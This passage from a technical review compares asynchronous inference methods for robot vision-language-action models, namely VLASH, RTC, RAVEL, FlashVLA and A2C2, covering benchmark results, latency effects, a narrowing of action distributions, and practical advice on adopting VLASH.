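However, the table compares methods running with different settings, because Wu and colleagues chose the best settings for each one in preliminary trials. VLASH ran the model twice a second, while training-time RTC and naive switching ran it once, so those two methods used older images. Legato used five rounds of refinement instead of ten and sent actions to the robot at 50 Hz instead of 30. Image age can't explain the whole ranking, because the original RTC ran the model three times a second and still came last.

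Wu and colleagues also measured the delays outside the model. An image reached the program about 50 ms after the camera took it, and the arm began to follow a command after another 15 ms. Together these delays are about as long as the 62 ms that π0.5 took to compute a chunk. The measured joint angles were also 26 ms old, nearly a full control step at 30 Hz. VLASH rolls the state forward from that measurement, so an implementation that counts only the model's latency will roll it forward almost one step too few.

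### Moving objects with RAVEL

The *RAVEL* paper compares VLASH with other methods on objects that move by themselves. Like πR², RAVEL keeps a queue of partly refined actions and runs the large vision-language part in the background. The action part also receives the age of the latest background result.

On an xArm7, a real arm with seven joints, the team trained π0.5 to return table-tennis balls from a launcher and to pick a cube off a moving conveyor belt. Each method had 20 attempts per task:

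| Method | Balls returned | Cubes picked up | Median age of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that waits | 0 | 0 | 309 ms |
| Naive switching | 1 | 4 | 236 ms |
| Original RTC | 0 | 0 | 465 ms |
| VLASH | 5 | 18 | 244 ms |
| RAVEL | 15 | 19 | 118 ms |

The rows for naive switching and VLASH best show what VLASH itself contributes. Both methods used images of almost the same age, but VLASH picked up 18 cubes and naive switching picked up four, a gap far too large to be chance. Most of the difference must come from the predicted state and the training that goes with it. Offset training may also have taught the model to aim ahead of the cube, since a conveyor belt always moves the same way.

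For table tennis, fresher images seem to have mattered more. RAVEL's images were half as old as VLASH's, and RAVEL returned three times as many balls. VLASH returned five balls and naive switching returned one, but that difference could be luck. VLASH's result also doesn't contradict the 11 out of 20 in the revised VLASH paper, because the robot, ball and settings were different.

VLASH did much worse in simulation. The team adapted it to DynamicVLA, the small model for moving objects, and ran 1,800 attempts per method:

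| Method, using DynamicVLA | Success |
|---|---|
| Robot that waits | 26.1% |
| DynamicVLA's own skipping rule | 35.5% |
| VLASH | 18.8% |
| FASTER | 23.8% |
| RAVEL | 44.1% |
| RAVEL with the current image as well | 46.9% |

Here VLASH did worse than waiting, partly because of latency. DynamicVLA took a median of 371 ms per chunk on the team's RTX 4090, compared with the 226 ms its developers measured on another processor. The VLASH version therefore requested each new chunk ten control steps, or 400 ms, in advance. The robot then ran ten actions from each chunk, so its actions were based on images 400 to 760 ms old. An object moving at 0.1 m/s travels 4 to 8 cm in that time.

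The team suggests that another cause is that this version used the estimated state twice. DynamicVLA plans movements relative to the robot's state, so the estimate was both an input and the starting point for turning those movements into target positions. If the arm lagged behind the estimate, the error would affect the plan and then shift its targets. With joint targets that don't depend on a starting point, as in the table-tennis task, the error enters only once.

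The low score may also be due more to retraining DynamicVLA on shifted examples than to VLASH itself. The *RAVEL* team trained its own version without VLASH, pairing old images with later actions and still producing whole chunks, and it succeeded only 16.8% of the time. FASTER also did worse than the robot that waited. The simulation is therefore good evidence that offset training doesn't reliably make up for a slow model, but weak evidence about VLASH with π0.5 on a fast processor.

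### FlashVLA, by members of the VLASH team

*FlashVLA* (Li, Tang and Liu, 2026) is a later alternative from a team that includes two of VLASH's authors. It uses a queue like those of πR² and RAVEL, but fills it with whole chunks, so that each run of the model finishes one chunk. While refining a later chunk, the model can use the chunks ahead of it, which contain the robot's upcoming movements, so it doesn't need a predicted state. However, the robot has to stand still at the start of each task while the queue fills, which takes three runs of the model if the queue holds four chunks.

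The main comparison with VLASH uses RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Both methods used π0.5 and ran 16 actions per chunk:

| Method | No delay | Delay of one step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary π0.5 | 86.0% | – |
| VLASH | – | 86.9% |
| FlashVLA | 90.5% | 90.6% |

FlashVLA scored 3.7 points higher than VLASH at a delay of one step, but this doesn't show that it handles delay better. It was already 4.5 points ahead of ordinary π0.5 when the robot waited, and neither FlashVLA nor VLASH lost accuracy when the delay was introduced. FlashVLA's lead over VLASH stayed between 3.7 and 4.7 points across all the delays tested, and it scored 89.8% at a delay of four steps.

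Most of FlashVLA's lead comes from long tasks. With no delay, it raised success on the longest group from 53.0% to 89.6% but did slightly worse than π0.5 on short tasks. Li and colleagues think the queue acts as a short memory of the plan, which helps when a task takes many chunks.

The LIBERO comparison is harder to interpret. FlashVLA scored at least 97.5% at delays of one to four steps, while its paper lists 93.1% for VLASH at a delay of four. But the VLASH figures, including the number of steps and the seconds per episode, match those in the first version of the VLASH paper, so the FlashVLA team appears to have copied them instead of running VLASH again.

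The paper credits FlashVLA with a 2.43-fold speedup and VLASH with at most 1.64-fold, but these figures aren't directly comparable either. Tang and colleagues calculated VLASH's times for a 30 Hz control loop, in which a step takes at least 33 ms, and VLASH had already reached that limit at a delay of four steps. FlashVLA's 22 ms per step comes from a simulation that could run faster than 30 Hz.

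FlashVLA shortens the computation, which VLASH can't do. On an RTX 4090 with two images, it cut π0.5's latency from 45.8 to 26.7 ms, with the same software optimisations for both. If the model runs continuously, the maximum reaction latency falls from 92 to 53 ms. In trials on a real arm, FlashVLA scored 84.4%, against 80.0% for both the waiting robot and the original RTC, and 75.6% for naive switching. Each method had only 15 attempts at each of three tasks, so these differences could be due to chance. The trials didn't include VLASH.

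### Whether asynchronous models make narrower choices

Zoellner, O'Mahoney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution Alignment* that asynchronous methods can leave a robot with a narrower range of actions to choose from than the original model had. A success rate does not measure this, because it only measures whether the robot finishes a task.

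Suppose a robot can pick up either of two identical cubes. An ordinary model given an image of the gripper midway between them might choose either one. In the demonstrations, however, a person moving left usually took the left cube. A model trained to continue committed actions learns that pattern, so after moving left it will nearly always choose the left cube.

The paper expresses this as an equation. Let $o^-$ be the observation when the computation starts, $P$ the committed actions, $o^+$ the observation at the switch, and $U$ the actions after it. If $o^-$ and $P$ fully determine $o^+$, then

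$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(U \mid o^-, P)\,\big\|\,p(U \mid o^+)\big)\Big] = I\big(U;\ o^-, P \mid o^+\big)$$

The left side is the average difference between what the asynchronous model and the ordinary one learn to do next. The right side measures how much the past helps predict the demonstrator's next actions once the present observation is known. It is zero only if demonstrators choose their actions from the present situation alone, which they often don't. The mismatch therefore remains even if the robot moves exactly as predicted and both models learn perfectly.

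Zoellner and colleagues measured the effect by sampling many chunks from SmolVLA at the same moment, with and without asynchronous inference. In one example from a tool-hanging task with a delay of ten steps, training-time RTC covered 14% of the original model's range of actions. The practical maximum is about 85%, which is how much two separate sets of samples from the original model covered each other.

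One remedy, Recursive Flow-Field Distillation, trains the asynchronous model to imitate what the original model would do at the switch, instead of what the demonstrator did next. This restored nearly the full range at most of the tested moments. A second remedy prepares 32 candidate chunks during the delay. Once the new image arrives, a small network chooses among them in about 12 ms. With both remedies, the robot matched the original model on LIBERO and kept about 80% of its success on RoboMimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Existing asynchronous methods kept about 30 percentage points less.

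A wider range doesn't always help. With a single candidate, the new training did best on RoboMimic but only about as well as training-time RTC on LIBERO. A narrow range can also help by keeping the robot from changing routes halfway past an obstacle.

Zoellner and colleagues didn't test VLASH, though their argument probably applies to it in a weaker form. VLASH doesn't give the model the committed actions, but it combines an image of the arm's old position with a state containing its new position, and the difference shows which way the arm is moving. A model could therefore still learn that a movement to the left usually ends at the left cube.

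### Why the rankings change

Which problem matters most depends on how many actions the robot runs from each chunk. In Agouzoul's LIBERO test, an episode lasted about 200 control steps and each chunk supplied 50 actions, so the robot switched chunks only about four times. Both forms of RTC act at the switch, so they had few chances to help, while A2C2 could correct every action. In the Kinetix tests, the robot switched as often as the delay allowed, so methods that improve the transition had many more chances to help.

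The old images at the end of a long chunk are a more likely cause of RTC's weakness on LIBERO than the one Agouzoul suggests, which is that long chunks increase the share of committed actions. For a fixed delay, a longer chunk lowers that share. At a delay of eight steps, committed actions make up half of a 16-action chunk but only 16% of a 50-action one.

What moves in the scene matters just as much. In LIBERO, little moves by itself, so a model that is given the arm's future position has nearly all the new information it needs. This explains why VLASH's scores stayed almost flat up to a delay of 20 steps when it received the true future state. *EagleVLA* predicts that VLASH becomes less effective as latency grows, and the DynamicVLA simulation, with moving objects and a long delay, fits that prediction. In the conveyor belt test, where the cube moved steadily and the images were newer,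 VLASH's result was within one cube of RAVEL's.

Which method ranks higher can also depend on the underlying model. A2C2 corrects a weak model's errors as well as the effects of delay, so it has more room to improve SmolVLA, which has a 61% success rate, than π0.5, which has a 97% success rate. No published test has compared A2C2 and VLASH using π0.5 or on a real robot.

### Using VLASH

Tang and colleagues have released their code for fine-tuning models and running the robot. They ran their robot trials with π0.5 on a laptop with one consumer graphics processor. Fine-tuning takes more computing power, and Agouzoul used four H100 processors even for SmolVLA, though the memory-saving options mentioned earlier are meant for much smaller machines.

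Using VLASH with other models may require some programming. To use it with DynamicVLA, the *RAVEL* team had to write its own training code and decide how the predicted state should fit with that model's relative actions. A developer has to make the same decision for any new robot, and also decide how to predict the robot's future state.

Other researchers have built VLASH into software that makes such choices easier to test. Agouzoul's code can run all four methods under the same conditions. Wu and colleagues released a system for real robots in which VLASH is one of six interchangeable asynchronous methods that share the same cameras, communication and controls. The system records which chunk each action came from, so an operator can trace a jerk in the movement to a particular switch between chunks.

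Agouzoul recommends the original RTC when retraining is impossible and the delay is short, training-time RTC when chunks are short, and A2C2 when chunks are long. VLASH suits a robot whose future state the program can predict accurately and whose range of delays the developer knows before fine-tuning. An arm with joint-position targets and its own computer usually meets both conditions. Training-time RTC did no better than naive switching in the T-shirt trials, which is a reason to test VLASH on such an arm even where Agouzoul recommends another method.
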